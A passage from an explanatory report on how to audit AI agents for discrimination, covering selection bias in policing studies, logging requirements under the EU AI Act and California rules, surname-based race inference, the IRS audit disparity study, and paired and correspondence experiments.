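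Each side is persuasive about its own example. A prosecutor who works only from a written file is much easier to study than an officer on the street. An AI agent can be more like the prosecutor, because an operator can save the exact text the agent received. With that text, an auditor has a reasonable chance of testing how the agent treats people after selecting them. But the text doesn't help the auditor study people the agent never selected, and it can't supply a comparison where none exists. In the example, officers stopped no one from A for trivial conduct, so an auditor can't learn from the records how they would have treated such a person.

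### Choosing a population benchmark

Researchers would not need to estimate ρ if they knew how many people of each group the officers had encountered. Knox and colleagues show that two additional numbers, the total encounters with minority and with white civilians in comparable circumstances, would be enough to estimate the overall effect of race on force. *Post-treatment problems* (2025) reaches the same result.

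Zhao, Keele and colleagues (2021), in *A Note on Posttreatment Selection in Studying Racial Discrimination in Policing*, reduce this to a single quantity, the share of encounters that involve each group. They write the risk of force for one group relative to the other as

true risk ratio = risk ratio among people stopped × bias factor,

where the bias factor is the odds that a stop involves a member of group B divided by the odds that an encounter does. In the example, the risk ratio among people stopped is 8/10 = 0.8, and stops involve B at odds of 2 to 1. If officers encountered equal numbers from each group, the bias factor is 2 and the true ratio is 1.6. If they encountered twice as many people from B, the factor is 1 and the ratio stays at 0.8. The conclusion flips with a number that isn't in the records.

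The number of people officers encounter is usually a guess. Zhao and colleagues estimated it from a population survey of the New York metropolitan area and concluded that the usual analysis may understate the effect of race by a factor of 10 or more. But the area is larger than the city, and its residents aren't the same as the people officers see. Knox and colleagues distrust such proxies because police frequently stop people who live elsewhere. *Causal inference and racial bias in policing* (2024) argues for data on where people actually go, which should approximate encounters better than a count of residents does.

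A benchmark can also be too broad. *Sequential Sensitivity Analysis for Multiple Assumptions* (Leavitt, Bowers and Miratrix, 2026) restricts its analysis to encounters that could have led to a stop, because other encounters would add zeros and shrink the measured effect. An auditor of fee waivers would likewise shrink the measured effect by including borrowers with no late fee in the choice set.

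Leavitt and colleagues also question whether encounters are comparable. Officers have some choice over where they patrol, and those who use force more readily may spend more time in places with more minority residents. Their method assumes a level of discrimination in stops and lets the odds that an encounter involves a minority civilian vary, even within the same patrol area and conditions. In the New York data, plausible discrimination in stops implied a substantial racial disparity in force. But modest variation in whom officers encountered could explain that disparity without discrimination in the use of force, and census data suggested that such variation was possible in most patrol areas. An agent that writes its own searches resembles an officer who chooses where to patrol, so a log of every option it was shown would leave the same doubt unless the log also included its searches.

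Knox and colleagues propose a study that avoids much of the problem. Highway cameras would photograph every passing car, or a random sample, and researchers would match number plates to police records to see which cars officers stopped. The cameras would record a car whether or not an officer took an interest in it. A log of the choice set should likewise record people whether or not the agent took an interest in them, which is a reason to take the log directly from the search software rather than from the agent's own account of whom it considered.

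### The veil-of-darkness test

Another approach, the veil-of-darkness test, needs no benchmark. Grogger and Ridgeway introduced it in a 2006 study of traffic stops, and Knox and colleagues cite it as a rare attempt to get around selection. The test assumes that officers can't easily see a driver's race at night. Researchers compare the racial mix of stops in daylight and after dark, ideally at the same time of day. At 6.30 in the evening, for example, it is light in summer and dark in winter, but many of the same people are driving home.

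Suppose group B accounts for 40 per cent of stops at that hour in daylight and 32 per cent in the dark. The odds that a stop involves B are 0.67 in daylight and 0.47 in the dark. Both odds depend on B's unknown share of drivers, but dividing the first by the second cancels out that share and gives 1.4. This suggests that seeing the driver's race made officers more likely to stop members of B.

The cancellation works only if the mix of drivers and the way they drive don't change with daylight. Street lighting weakens the test, and so does any proxy officers can still see, such as the type of car. The test also misses discrimination that doesn't depend on seeing the driver, for example in where commanders send patrols.

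An agent's operator may create a similar situation by accident. If a software update removed first names from the search results one day in March, an auditor could compare group B's share of contacts before and after the update. The auditor wouldn't need to count the people passed over, as long as the pool of customers and the agent's task stayed the same. The log would need to record exactly what the search returned, to establish that the names disappeared and that the agent couldn't still find them in its memory.

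### What standards and laws require

None of the main logging rules calls for the choice set by name, although some would preserve parts of it.

OpenTelemetry is a widely used open standard for the data that software produces about its own operation. Its conventions for generative AI define time-stamped records of calls to an agent, a model or a tool. In the versions published in 2025, an operator could also record the system instructions, the messages to and from the model, and the arguments and results of each tool call. A search tool's results would often include the options shown and their order. But these fields were off by default because they can be large and contain sensitive information. Without them, an auditor might learn only that the agent ran a search.

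The EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (Article 12). High-risk uses include recruitment, some decisions about allocating work, and credit scoring. Providers and the organisations that use the systems must generally keep any logs they control for at least six months (Articles 19 and 26). For most systems, the Act gives the purposes of the logs, such as identifying risks and monitoring operation, but doesn't list the fields they must contain. An operator could therefore argue that an ordinary action log is enough, though an auditor could reply that monitoring a recruiting system for discrimination requires knowing whom it passed over.

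The Act does list minimum fields for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. The log must identify the database and the period of use, but it must include input data only when the search led to a match. Like police files, these records can leave out people the system scanned but did not flag. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

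California's employment regulations come closer. Since October 2025, they have required employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years, along with applications and other personnel records. This data includes both the inputs to a system's decisions and the outputs. An employer that receives a ranked list of 500 applicants and interviews 10 would therefore seem to need to keep the data on all 500. But employers must preserve records they made or received, and the regulations don't clearly require a sourcing agent to create a record of people who never applied.

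PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) describes a Stanford study of more than four million applications to 150 employers. The researchers estimated that about 40,000 more applications from qualified Black and Asian candidates would have advanced if the hiring platform had recommended all racial groups at equal rates. They could make this estimate because rejected applications still leave a record. PYMNTS also reports that California lawmakers are considering further transparency and testing requirements.

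### Cost, privacy and sampling

Operators have two reasonable objections to logging the choice set. The first is the storage it requires, which depends mostly on what they save. A list of 1,000 identifiers at 16 bytes each takes up 16 kilobytes, so a million such lists would need 16 gigabytes. Saving 400 kilobytes of text that the agent read before each of those million decisions would take 400 gigabytes. An operator can reduce the storage needed by logging only identifiers and keeping dated copies of the database they refer to. That doesn't work for a search of the open web, where the results are lost unless the operator saves them.

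Privacy is the harder objection. A lender already holds data on the borrowers its agent passes over, but a recruiting agent would build files on strangers who may never learn it considered them. Under EU data protection law, organisations may hold no more personal data than their purpose requires. Replacing names with codes and deleting entries on a fixed schedule would reduce the risk. Group totals are enough for some audits, as in the result Knox and colleagues derive for police encounters. But an auditor with only totals can't later check whether the groups differed in a relevant way that the operator didn't think to count.

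Random sampling helps with both objections. Suppose an agent contacted 2,000 of the 100,000 people it could have contacted, 1,500 from group A and 500 from group B. The operator keeps records for a random 1,000 of the 98,000 people the agent passed over, and 500 of them are from each group. The auditor can then estimate that the agent passed over about 49,000 people in each group, which gives selection rates of 3.0 per cent for A and 1.0 per cent for B. Allowing for sampling error, the true rate lies between about 2.8 and 3.2 per cent for A and between 0.95 and 1.1 per cent for B. The disparity is clear even though the operator kept only about 1 per cent of the records of people passed over.

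The sample is much less informative when the auditor needs to compare similar people. If only 5 per cent of those passed over were behind on their payments, the sample would include about 50 of them, too few to detect anything but a large gap. The operator can keep records for a higher proportion of the people most similar to those the agent chose, as long as it logs each person's probability of being included so that the auditor can weight the records correctly. It must also draw the sample at random when the agent makes its choice, because an operator that picks which records to keep after seeing the results could hide a disparity.

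## How can an auditor learn which group each recipient belongs to?

Even a log that lists everyone the agent could have chosen rarely includes their race, sex or religion. To calculate selection rates by group, an auditor has to get this information elsewhere or infer it, and errors can make a disparity look larger or smaller than it is.

### Actual group and perceived group

A recipient's actual group is usually the one they would say they belong to. Their perceived group is the one that cues such as their name, photo or language suggest to the agent. A language model may never name a group, so "perceived" here means only that these cues affect what the model does.

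Suppose 200 of the lender's 500 B customers have names that the agent treats as typical of group A. The agent contacts 30 per cent of the customers it perceives as A and 10 per cent of those it perceives as B, a gap of 20 percentage points. It contacts 30 per cent of actual A customers and 18 per cent of actual B customers, a gap of 12 points.

Both figures are correct. An auditor looking for disparate treatment needs the perceived group, as does an experiment that changes the name on an application, because an agent can react only to what it detects. To look for disparate impact, the auditor needs the actual group, because a neutral rule can burden B customers whom the agent never identifies as B. An auditor who uses the actual group to look for disparate treatment may miss much of it, as happens here with the 12-point figure.

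### Where group data can come from

Self-report is the best source for a recipient's actual group, but many people don't answer. Daniel Ho, who co-wrote the tax-audit study, said in Bloomberg Government's *IRS Purge of Bias in Low-Income Audits Threatened by GOP Cuts* that response rates fell sharply at some agencies that made race questions voluntary. If the people who answer differ from those who don't, the measured disparity may not hold for everyone.

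An auditor can sometimes link the log to official records in which people have stated their group. For example, several US states record race when people register to vote. Linking by name and address loses people who have moved or have a common name, and voter files leave out anyone who isn't registered.

People can also judge a recipient's perceived group from a name or photo, but this captures their perception rather than the agent's. An auditor could get closer to the agent's perception by asking its model to guess each recipient's group from the text the agent received. But a model that can guess someone's group when asked may not have used that information when choosing whom to act on.

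### Inferring race from a surname and an address

The most common method in the United States is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. It combines how common a surname is in each racial group with the racial make-up of the area where the person lives:

Pr(group | surname, area) = Pr(surname | group) × Pr(group | area) ÷ the sum of this product over all groups.

Suppose 0.6 per cent of group B and 0.1 per cent of group A have a certain surname, and a customer with that surname lives in an area that is 25 per cent B and 75 per cent A. Multiplying each group's surname rate by its share of the area gives 0.006 × 0.25 = 0.0015 for B and 0.001 × 0.75 = 0.00075 for A. The probability that the customer belongs to B is therefore 0.0015 ÷ 0.00225, or 67 per cent. An auditor can add a first name in the same way. If this customer's first name is twice as common in B as in A, the odds double from 2:1 to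 4:1, and the probability rises to 80 per cent.

The formula assumes that names and addresses are unrelated within each group, which fails if, for instance, relatives with the same surname live near one another. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) notes that the US census often undercounts minority groups and that its surname files omit many of their rarer surnames, so the errors tend to be correlated with race. The method also needs official tables of names and places by group, which many countries don't publish.

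### How errors in the inferred group distort a disparity

Accurate predictions of race can still produce an inaccurate estimate of a disparity. *A calibrated BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (2023) points out that the estimate is biased if the prediction errors are correlated with the outcome, even when those errors average nearly zero across the population.

The simplest approach is to assign each person to their most likely group. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) examined why such methods had been found to exaggerate disparities, and showed that they can also understate them. It proposed counting each person partly in each group, in proportion to their probability of belonging to it. A customer with a 67 per cent probability of belonging to B then counts as 0.67 of a B customer and 0.33 of an A customer.

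Suppose the lender's customers live in two areas of 500 people each. North is 80 per cent B and South is 20 per cent B, and the auditor knows only where each customer lives. In one scenario the agent contacts 10 per cent of people in North and 30 per cent in South, regardless of group. In the other it contacts 10 per cent of B customers and 30 per cent of A customers, regardless of area. The gap between the groups, in percentage points, is:

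| | Agent selects by area | Agent selects by group |
|---|---|---|
| True gap | 12 | 20 |
| Assigning the likeliest group | 20 | 12 |
| Weighting by probability | 12 | 7 |
| Straight-line estimate | 33 | 20 |

Assigning each person the most likely group overstates the gap in the first scenario because it counts everyone in North as B and everyone in South as A, so the whole difference between areas appears as a difference between groups. In the second scenario, it understates the gap because each area contains people from both groups, whom the agent treats differently.

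Weighting gives the exact gap in the first scenario because group makes no difference to selection within an area. It understates the gap in the second, where B customers do worse than their A neighbours. If B customers did better than their A neighbours, weighting would overstate the disadvantage to B.

Elzayn and colleagues combine weighting with the estimate in the last row. They fit a straight line to the relationship between selection and the predicted probability of belonging to B, and read off the difference between a probability of 0 and a probability of 1. Let D be the true gap, Y whether someone is selected (1 or 0), B whether they belong to the group (1 or 0), and b the predicted probability that they do. In a large sample,

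weighted estimate = D − E[Cov(Y, B | b)] ÷ Var(B)

straight-line estimate = D + E[Cov(Y, b | B)] ÷ Var(b).

The first covariance measures whether actual group is related to selection among people with the same predicted probability. The second measures whether predicted probability is related to selection among people in the same group. If both have the same sign, the true gap lies between the two estimates, as it does in the table, where one covariance is zero in each scenario. This result holds only if the probabilities are calibrated, so that 70 per cent of the people given a probability of 70 per cent belong to the group.

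*Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) gives a single estimate instead of a range by assuming that surnames have no effect on the outcome after accounting for race, address and other known traits. This may be reasonable for a process that ignores names, but it is a poor assumption for a language model that reads them. An agent that avoids people with distinctive B surnames, for example, would violate it.

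An auditor can also estimate each group's share of a list without assigning anyone to a group. *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (2021) uses this approach, known as quantification. In case 1 of the lending example, the agent contacted 150 A customers and 50 B customers. Suppose a name classifier correctly labels 80 per cent of B customers as B but also mislabels 10 per cent of A customers as B. It would label 55 of the 200 people contacted, or 27.5 per cent, as B. Correcting for the known error rates gives (0.275 − 0.10) ÷ (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.25, which is the true share. The same correction works for the 800 people the agent passed over. Without these corrections, the gap in selection rates would appear to be 14 points instead of 20.

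The correction relies on the classifier having the same error rates among people contacted and people passed over. If the agent avoids customers with recognisable B names, the B customers it does contact will have names that are harder to classify, and the correction will undercount them.

### How researchers found a racial gap in US tax audits

The IRS holds no data on taxpayers' race, so Elzayn and colleagues inferred it. They studied about 148 million tax returns for 2014, of which the IRS had audited roughly 780,000. They used each main filer's first name, surname and census block group (an area that typically has 600 to 3,000 people) to calculate the probability that the filer was Black. For the 27 per cent of returns that lacked one or more of these details, they used what was available.

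To check the method, the researchers matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina voter records that list self-reported race. The predictions were fairly well calibrated, though they seemed somewhat too low for people who claimed the earned income tax credit. Both covariances were positive, so the true gap should lie between the two estimates. Weighting gave audit rates of 1.24 per cent for Black taxpayers and 0.43 per cent for others, a gap of 0.81 percentage points, while the straight-line estimate of the gap was 1.34 points. The results were similar when the researchers predicted race from addresses alone, and in four other years between 2010 and 2018.

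Most of the gap arose among people who claimed the credit. The audit rate for Black claimants was 1.96 to 2.90 percentage points higher than for other claimants, while the gap among taxpayers who didn't claim it was 0.10 to 0.18 points. The range for non-claimants is less reliable because the North Carolina data did not confirm that the straight-line estimate was an upper limit for them.

The obvious explanation would be that Black claimants underreported more tax. Ordinary audits can't settle this, because they reveal errors only on the returns the IRS chose to examine. The researchers therefore used nearly 72,000 audits of randomly selected taxpayers from 2010 to 2014. They found that Black claimants faced higher audit rates than others who had underreported similar amounts. They then simulated different rules for choosing claimants, keeping the overall audit rate at its actual level of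 1.45 per cent:

| Whom the rule selects | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest total underreporting | 0.74% | 1.63% |
| Largest predicted total underreporting | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Largest overclaimed credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest predicted overclaimed credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |

The gap reverses when the aim changes from finding overclaimed credits to finding all underreported tax. Overclaimed credits often result from mistakes about who may claim a child, and these mistakes were more common on Black claimants' returns. The largest amounts of underreported tax came from people who hid business income, who were disproportionately non-Black. Returns with substantial business income cost about $370 each to audit, compared with $23 for other claimants' returns.

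Prediction errors seem to have widened the gap further, since the rule based on predicted overclaims produces a larger gap than the rule based on actual overclaims. The IRS checks birth records to see who may claim a child, and records for children claimed by Black taxpayers more often lacked the father's details. The researchers couldn't publish the confidential selection rules, so the simulations are indirect evidence about them. But the rule based on predicted overclaims produces audit rates close to the actual ones, which supports their explanation.

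Selection of claimants was largely automated and did not use race, so Elzayn and colleagues consider disparate treatment unlikely. An AI agent told to look for one kind of error could produce a similar gap without reacting to any sign of a recipient's group.

### What the IRS did about it

In a May 2023 letter to the Senate, the IRS said its initial findings supported the conclusion that Black taxpayers may be audited more than their share of the population would suggest. It said it had used inferred race only to analyse past audits and would never use it to select taxpayers for audit. In a second letter that September, the IRS (2023) said internal work had validated the study's general findings. It promised substantially fewer audits of refundable credits, and it had already changed how its risk scores used information about where children live.

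*Tax Enforcement* (2024), a report by GAO, the office that audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised how the IRS judged its system for selecting audits. The main measure was the share of audits that led to no change in tax. An audit counted as a success if the taxpayer did not reply, and IRS research found that Black taxpayers were less likely to reply. Because the agency used past results to plan new audits, it risked selecting people who tend not to answer letters instead of people who owe tax.

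The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration followed up in *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025). The responsible division had started 86,521 credit audits, down 53 per cent from 183,607 a year earlier. The IRS had also introduced a new scoring model and was developing two machine-learning pilots, but it had set no measurable goal for reducing the racial disparity. It agreed to monitor the demographics of audit selection every year.

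The fall in audits doesn't show that selection became more even. If the IRS had halved both groups' audit rates, from 3.00 and 1.04 per cent to 1.50 and 0.52 per cent, the gap in percentage points would also have halved, but Black claimants would still have been almost three times as likely to be audited. An auditor should therefore track both the difference and the ratio between the groups' rates.

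### Legal limits on holding group data

The law can make it hard to collect the data needed to test for discrimination. In the United States, Regulation B generally forbids lenders from asking credit applicants about their race, religion or sex. It makes exceptions for certain self-tests and requires mortgage lenders to collect some of this information for monitoring. These limits help explain why lending analysts often infer race.

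EU data protection law prohibits organisations from processing special categories of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion and health but not sex, unless an exception applies. The AI Act originally provided an exception for companies that develop high-risk AI systems and need such data to detect and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved it to a new Article 4a and extended it to organisations that use high-risk systems and to those that develop or use other AI systems. A lender that buys its fee-waiver agent from another company could now use this exception, but the extension doesn't require anyone to test for bias.

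The organisation may process the data only if doing so is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must also restrict reuse of the data, protect it with measures such as replacing names with codes, control who can access it, and document why it was needed. The organisation may not let other parties access the data, and must delete the data once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

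The ban on access by other parties could seriously hinder independent audits. An outside auditor might have to send its analysis code to the operator and receive only the totals. The deletion rule also makes it harder to check later whether a correction lasted, unless the operator has saved group totals or can justify collecting the data again.

The National Law Review reported in January 2026 that the EU's data protection bodies wanted the exception limited to strictly necessary processing, with a clearly defined scope and strong safeguards. The final text includes the strict necessity test, but EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, still concludes in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the law weakens or complicates safeguards for sensitive data.

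### Measuring a gap without exposing individuals

Airbnb, the home-rental platform, uses perceived race to measure racial gaps in a programme called Project Lighthouse. Fortune (2022) reported that Airbnb inferred perceived race from first names and profile photos for a random sample of 750,000 reservation requests made in 2021. Hosts accepted, or the system otherwise confirmed, 91.4 per cent of requests from guests perceived as Black and 94.1 per cent of those from guests perceived as white. Requests from guests perceived as Black therefore failed almost one and a half times as often. Airbnb's *2024 Project Lighthouse Update* (2025) explains that the measure begins when a guest clicks "Reserve", so it can't detect a disparity in which guests get that far.

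Airbnb protects guests' privacy with a technique called p-sensitive k-anonymity. It alters the records so that each combination of values appears in at least k of them. For example, if three guests had 2, 3 and 5 accepted requests, all three records might show the average, 3.33. Each set of matching records must also contain at least p different perceived races, so that someone who recognised a guest's booking figures could not use them to look up that guest's race.

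Averaging preserves the total number of accepted requests but can hide part of the gap. If the guest with 2 acceptances was perceived as Black and the guest with 5 as white, the altered records show no difference between them. Airbnb found that the anonymised data still had enough statistical power to measure whether its interventions reduced the gap. An operator that has fewer records or compares many small groups could lose much more of that power.

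### When the recipient is another agent

If the recipient is an AI agent, its group could be the vendor that supplies it, the model family it runs on, or the people it represents. An auditor can't infer the first two from census data. Vendor records or signed credentials are more reliable than asking the recipient, since language models sometimes misidentify themselves. But the experiment with mislabelled agents suggested that the label the audited agent saw can matter more than the recipient's actual group, so the log should preserve that label even when it is wrong.

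A preference for one vendor can disadvantage people, though it may also be a harmless judgement about quality. Suppose an agent accepts 60 per cent of offers from vendor X's agents and 40 per cent of those from vendor Y's. If 70 per cent of group A and 30 per cent of group B use X, and everyone else uses Y, the agent accepts 54 per cent of offers made on behalf of A and 46 per cent of those made on behalf of B. To find this 8-point gap, the auditor needs to know whom each agent represents, which perhaps only the vendors know.

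## What do paired tests and correspondence experiments measure?

Even with a complete log and accurate group data, an auditor may not know whether two recipients differed in some way that mattered to the agent. Researchers who study discrimination by people avoid this problem by creating the cases themselves. They present a decision-maker with two people who are alike in everything relevant except a group cue, and compare the responses. Paired tests send actors in person, while correspondence experiments send written applications or enquiries with randomly assigned group cues. Either design can establish that group membership changes decisions. But both normally begin when someone approaches the decision-maker, so they can miss discrimination in whom the decision-maker seeks out.

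### Tests with actors

In a housing test, the organiser recruits two people of different races, for example one Black and one white, who are similar in age and manner, and assigns them matching incomes, jobs and family circumstances. They visit the same letting agent separately, ask about the same advertised flat, and write down what happened without consulting each other. The organiser then compares whether the agent said the flat was available, what other homes the agent offered, and on what terms. In a lending test, the pair ask a loan officer about the same loan. US lending tests usually stop before a formal application, because knowingly making a false statement on a mortgage application is a federal crime.

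Paired tests of employers can continue through an interview to a job offer, but the two testers must seem identical to the employer in everything except group. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, point out that organisers match testers on traits such as height, weight, dialect and hairstyle, and train them for days, yet many differences remain. The testers also know the purpose of the study, and in one well-known project their training began with an introduction to employment discrimination. A tester who expects a cold reception may behave in a way that causes one. The method is also expensive, so studies use few pairs, and a single badly matched pair can largely determine the result.

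### Applications with random names

Bertrand and Mullainathan avoided these problems by sending résumés instead of people. They took real résumés from two job websites, removed the names, and changed the schools and employers. They used Boston résumés as templates for Chicago and vice versa, so that no employer would recognise the original. They sorted the altered résumés into a stronger and a weaker pool.

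To find names that signal race, Bertrand and Mullainathan searched Massachusetts birth records from 1974 to 1979 for first names much more common among Black babies than white babies, or the reverse. They then asked people in public places in Chicago what race they associated with each name. They dropped names that many people didn't associate with the expected race, such as Maurice and Jerome, which were distinctively Black in the records.

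For most job advertisements, the researchers sent two stronger and two weaker résumés, and in each pair they randomly gave one a Black-sounding name and the other a white-sounding name. Employers requested interviews by voicemail or, occasionally, email. Between July 2001 and May 2002, the researchers sent 4,870 résumés in answer to more than 1,300 advertisements in Boston and Chicago. Employers called back 9.65 per cent of the applicants with white-sounding names, or about one in 10, and 6.45 per cent of those with Black-sounding names, or about one in 15. The gap was as large as the increase in callbacks from eight more years of experience.

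The same résumé went out sometimes under one kind of name and sometimes under the other, chosen at random, so better qualifications can't explain the gap.

### Analysing a paired result

If an employer calls both members of a pair or neither, the pair provides no evidence about which group the employer prefers. The evidence comes from discordant pairs, where only one member succeeds. If group makes no difference, a discordant pair is equally likely to favour either member. McNemar's test checks whether the actual split is too uneven to be chance. With b discordant pairs favouring group A and c favouring group B,

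χ² = (b − c)² ÷ (b + c).

A value above 3.84 would occur less than 5 per cent of the time by chance.

Bertrand and Mullainathan report results for each advertisement, which allows the same calculation with advertisements in place of pairs:

| Outcome | Advertisements |
|---|---|
| No callbacks | 1,103 |
| Equal callbacks for both groups | 63 |
| More callbacks for white-sounding names | 111 |
| More callbacks for Black-sounding names | 46 |

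The test uses only the last two rows. It gives (111 − 46)² ÷ (111 + 46) = 4,225 ÷ 157 = 26.9. A value at least this large would occur by chance less than once in a million experiments.

The résumés sent to any one employer also differed in experience and layout, so an employer could prefer one for reasons unrelated to the name. The counts therefore don't show that 111 employers discriminated against Black applicants or that 46 discriminated against white ones. The difference between the two counts, 65 advertisements or 4.9 per cent of the total, is a better guide to the effect of the names.

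The test can establish little about one decision-maker from only a few pairs. Even if every discordant pair favours group A, it takes six such pairs to reach significance at the 5 per cent level. If both directions are equally likely, the chance of all six going the same way is 2 × (½)⁶, or about 3 per cent. Only 12 per cent of the advertisements in this experiment produced a discordant result, and at that rate an investigator would need about 50 tests of the same employer to expect six.

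### What an average gap hides

Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, designed an experiment large enough to study individual firms. They aimed to apply for 125 entry-level jobs at each of 108 large employers, with every job in a different county so that one manager was unlikely to handle several. They planned to send each job four pairs of applications, a day or two apart, with one distinctively Black and one distinctively white name in each pair. After the first round, software submitted most of the applications. In total, the researchers sent 83,643 applications for 11,114 jobs between October 2019 and April 2021.

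Employers contacted about 25 per cent of applicants with white names and 23 per cent of those with Black names within 30 days. After adjustment for other characteristics, the gap was 2.1 percentage points, or 9 per cent of the contact rate for Black names. The gap varied widely among firms, and the fifth of firms that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts lost by applicants with Black names.

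The gender results show more clearly how an average can mislead. Employers overall contacted men and women at the same rate because firms that favoured men roughly offset firms that favoured women. The gender gap in contact rates had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points across firms, compared with 1.9 for the race gap. An auditor who pools results from several AI agents could likewise wrongly clear them all if their biases offset each other.

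The gap also varied within firms. A 2.1-point average could mean a gap of 2.1 points at every job, or a gap of 30 points at 7 per cent of jobs and none at the rest. Kline and colleagues compared the results of separate applications to the same job and established that employers discriminated against Black names in at least 7 per cent of jobs, though the true share could be much higher.

Identifying the firms responsible is difficult even with 1,000 applications to each. If the responses were independent, the standard error of one firm's racial gap would be about 2.7 points, which is larger than the average gap. Sending pairs to the same job reduces this noise but doesn't eliminate it. The researchers therefore used the pattern across all 108 firms to estimate how much of each firm's gap was likely due to chance. They identified 23 firms as discriminating against Black applicants, and expected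 no more than about one of the 23 to be a mistake. These firms accounted for nearly 40 per cent of the lost contacts.

Two years later the researchers published the firms' names. *A Discrimination Report Card* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2024) graded 97 of the firms. It ranked one firm below another only when the evidence was fairly strong, which for a single pair means a probability of at least 80 per cent that the lower-ranked firm discriminates more. This rule produced three grades. The average racial gap in contact rates was 24 per cent among firms with the worst grade and 3 per cent among those with the best. The researchers expected about 4 per cent of all pairs of firms to be in the wrong order.

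Only two firms received the worst grade. When the researchers also took each firm's industry into account, they sorted firms into four grades and gave nine firms the worst, but the expected share of misordered pairs rose to 5.6 per cent. The second version is more informative, but a firm's grade depends partly on how its competitors behave. The researchers say that neither version is a finding that a firm broke the law.

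### Do names measure race or class?

A name can suggest a person's class as well as race. If employers associate Lakisha with a poorer family than Emily, an experiment that compares their callback rates may partly measure class bias. Bertrand and Mullainathan compared each name's callback rate with the education of mothers who gave their children that name, and found little relationship. Living in a better neighbourhood also didn't help applicants with Black names more than those with white names, though it might have if employers had assumed from the names that the Black applicants were poorer.

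Kline and colleagues found no differences in contact rates between first names of the same race and sex that they could distinguish from chance. When they later ranked the names by contact rate, the names fell into two groups that corresponded closely to race but not to sex. This is good evidence that the individual name matters less than the race it signals. It can't rule out that employers associate all distinctively Black names with a lower social class, but an employer who does that is still treating applicants differently because of a racial stereotype.

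A name also fails as a cue if the decision-maker doesn't notice or recognise it. Researchers can check this directly with a language model by asking it to identify the applicant's race and sex. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues took 801 real applications for teaching jobs and made eight versions of each, changing names, pronouns and other details to signal four racial groups and two sexes. They tested eight models, all now old, and in most cases the models' answers matched the intended race and sex more than 90 per cent of the time. The models rated women somewhat higher than men, and minority applicants generally higher than white ones.

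The researchers also found that models could often infer race and sex from applications with the names and pronouns removed. A name swap can therefore miss some discrimination, because it leaves the other clues unchanged. An agent might ignore names but mark applicants down for details of their work history or way of speaking that indicate their race or sex.

### When unseen quality varies more in one group

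The economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman showed in 1993 that even a perfectly matched experiment can find a gap when employers do not penalise either group, or no gap when they do. *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies* (Neumark, 2012) explains the problem and proposes a correction.

Suppose an employer invites an applicant to interview if x + u − d > c. Here x is the quality shown on the résumé, u is quality the résumé doesn't show, d is a penalty applied only to group B, and c is the employer's bar. Suppose also that u is normally distributed, with an average of zero in both groups but a different standard deviation, s. Then

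chance of an invitation = Φ((x − d − c) ÷ s),

where Φ gives the share of a normal distribution that lies below a given number of standard deviations.

If s is 2 for group A and 1 for group B, the chances for a weak résumé one unit below the bar and a strong one a unit above it are:

| | Group A | Group B, no penalty | Group B, penalty of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak résumé | 31% | 16% | 7% |
| Strong résumé | 69% | 84% | 69% |

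When the employer does not penalise B, an experiment with weak résumés shows a large gap against B, and one with strong résumés shows a gap in B's favour. This happens because B is the less variable group, so unusual hidden strengths and weaknesses are both less common among its applicants. Weak applicants need such strengths to meet the employer's standard, while strong applicants only need to avoid such weaknesses. In the last column, the employer does penalise B, but an experiment with strong résumés shows no gap.

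Neumark's correction requires résumés of varying quality. In units of standard deviations, the invitation rate for A rises from −0.5 with the weak résumé to 0.5 with the strong one, while the rate for B with the penalty rises twice as far, from −1.5 to 0.5. If employers value the improvement equally in both groups, unseen quality must vary twice as much in A. Multiplying A's figures by two, to −1 and 1, puts both groups on the same scale. The difference between the groups is then 0.5 for both résumés, which is the penalty.

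The correction assumes that employers use a fixed bar, that unseen quality is normally distributed, and that employers value the same improvement equally in both groups. Researchers can partly test the last assumption when résumés vary in several characteristics, because each one should imply the same ratio. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, stronger résumés raised callbacks from 8.5 to 10.8 per cent for white-sounding names, but only from 6.2 to 6.7 per cent for Black-sounding names, an increase that could easily be due to chance. Under Neumark's assumption, this would suggest that unseen quality varies more among Black applicants. At such low callback rates, greater variation helps a group, so the measured gap would understate the penalty. But employers might instead have given Black applicants less credit for the same qualifications, which would itself be discrimination, and the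 correction would wrongly count this as a difference in variance.

How much this criticism matters depends on what the auditor wants to know. An employer who changes a decision because of a belief about how much a group varies has still treated two people differently because of their group, so the gap counts as disparate treatment under the causal reading. But the auditor can't treat the gap as a measure of hostility, or assume it would have the same size, or even the same direction, for stronger or weaker applicants. Auditors should therefore test an agent on weak, average and strong cases and report the results for each.

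### One stage of a longer process

Correspondence experiments measure callbacks rather than job offers. Bertrand and Mullainathan acknowledge that they couldn't convert their result into a gap in hiring or pay, though fewer interviews would probably mean fewer offers. Kline and colleagues cite research in which discrimination at the callback stage predicted later hiring decisions, but warn that an experiment can miss bias that appears only at later stages. A firm with no callback gap might still reject Black applicants more often after meeting them. Testers who attend interviews can follow the process further, but this introduces the problems with live actors.

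These experiments also miss jobs filled through personal contacts, because they draw their openings from newspaper advertisements and company websites. If employers who rely on contacts discriminate more, or if one group has fewer useful contacts, the callback gap understates the disadvantage.

### People who come forward and people who are sought out

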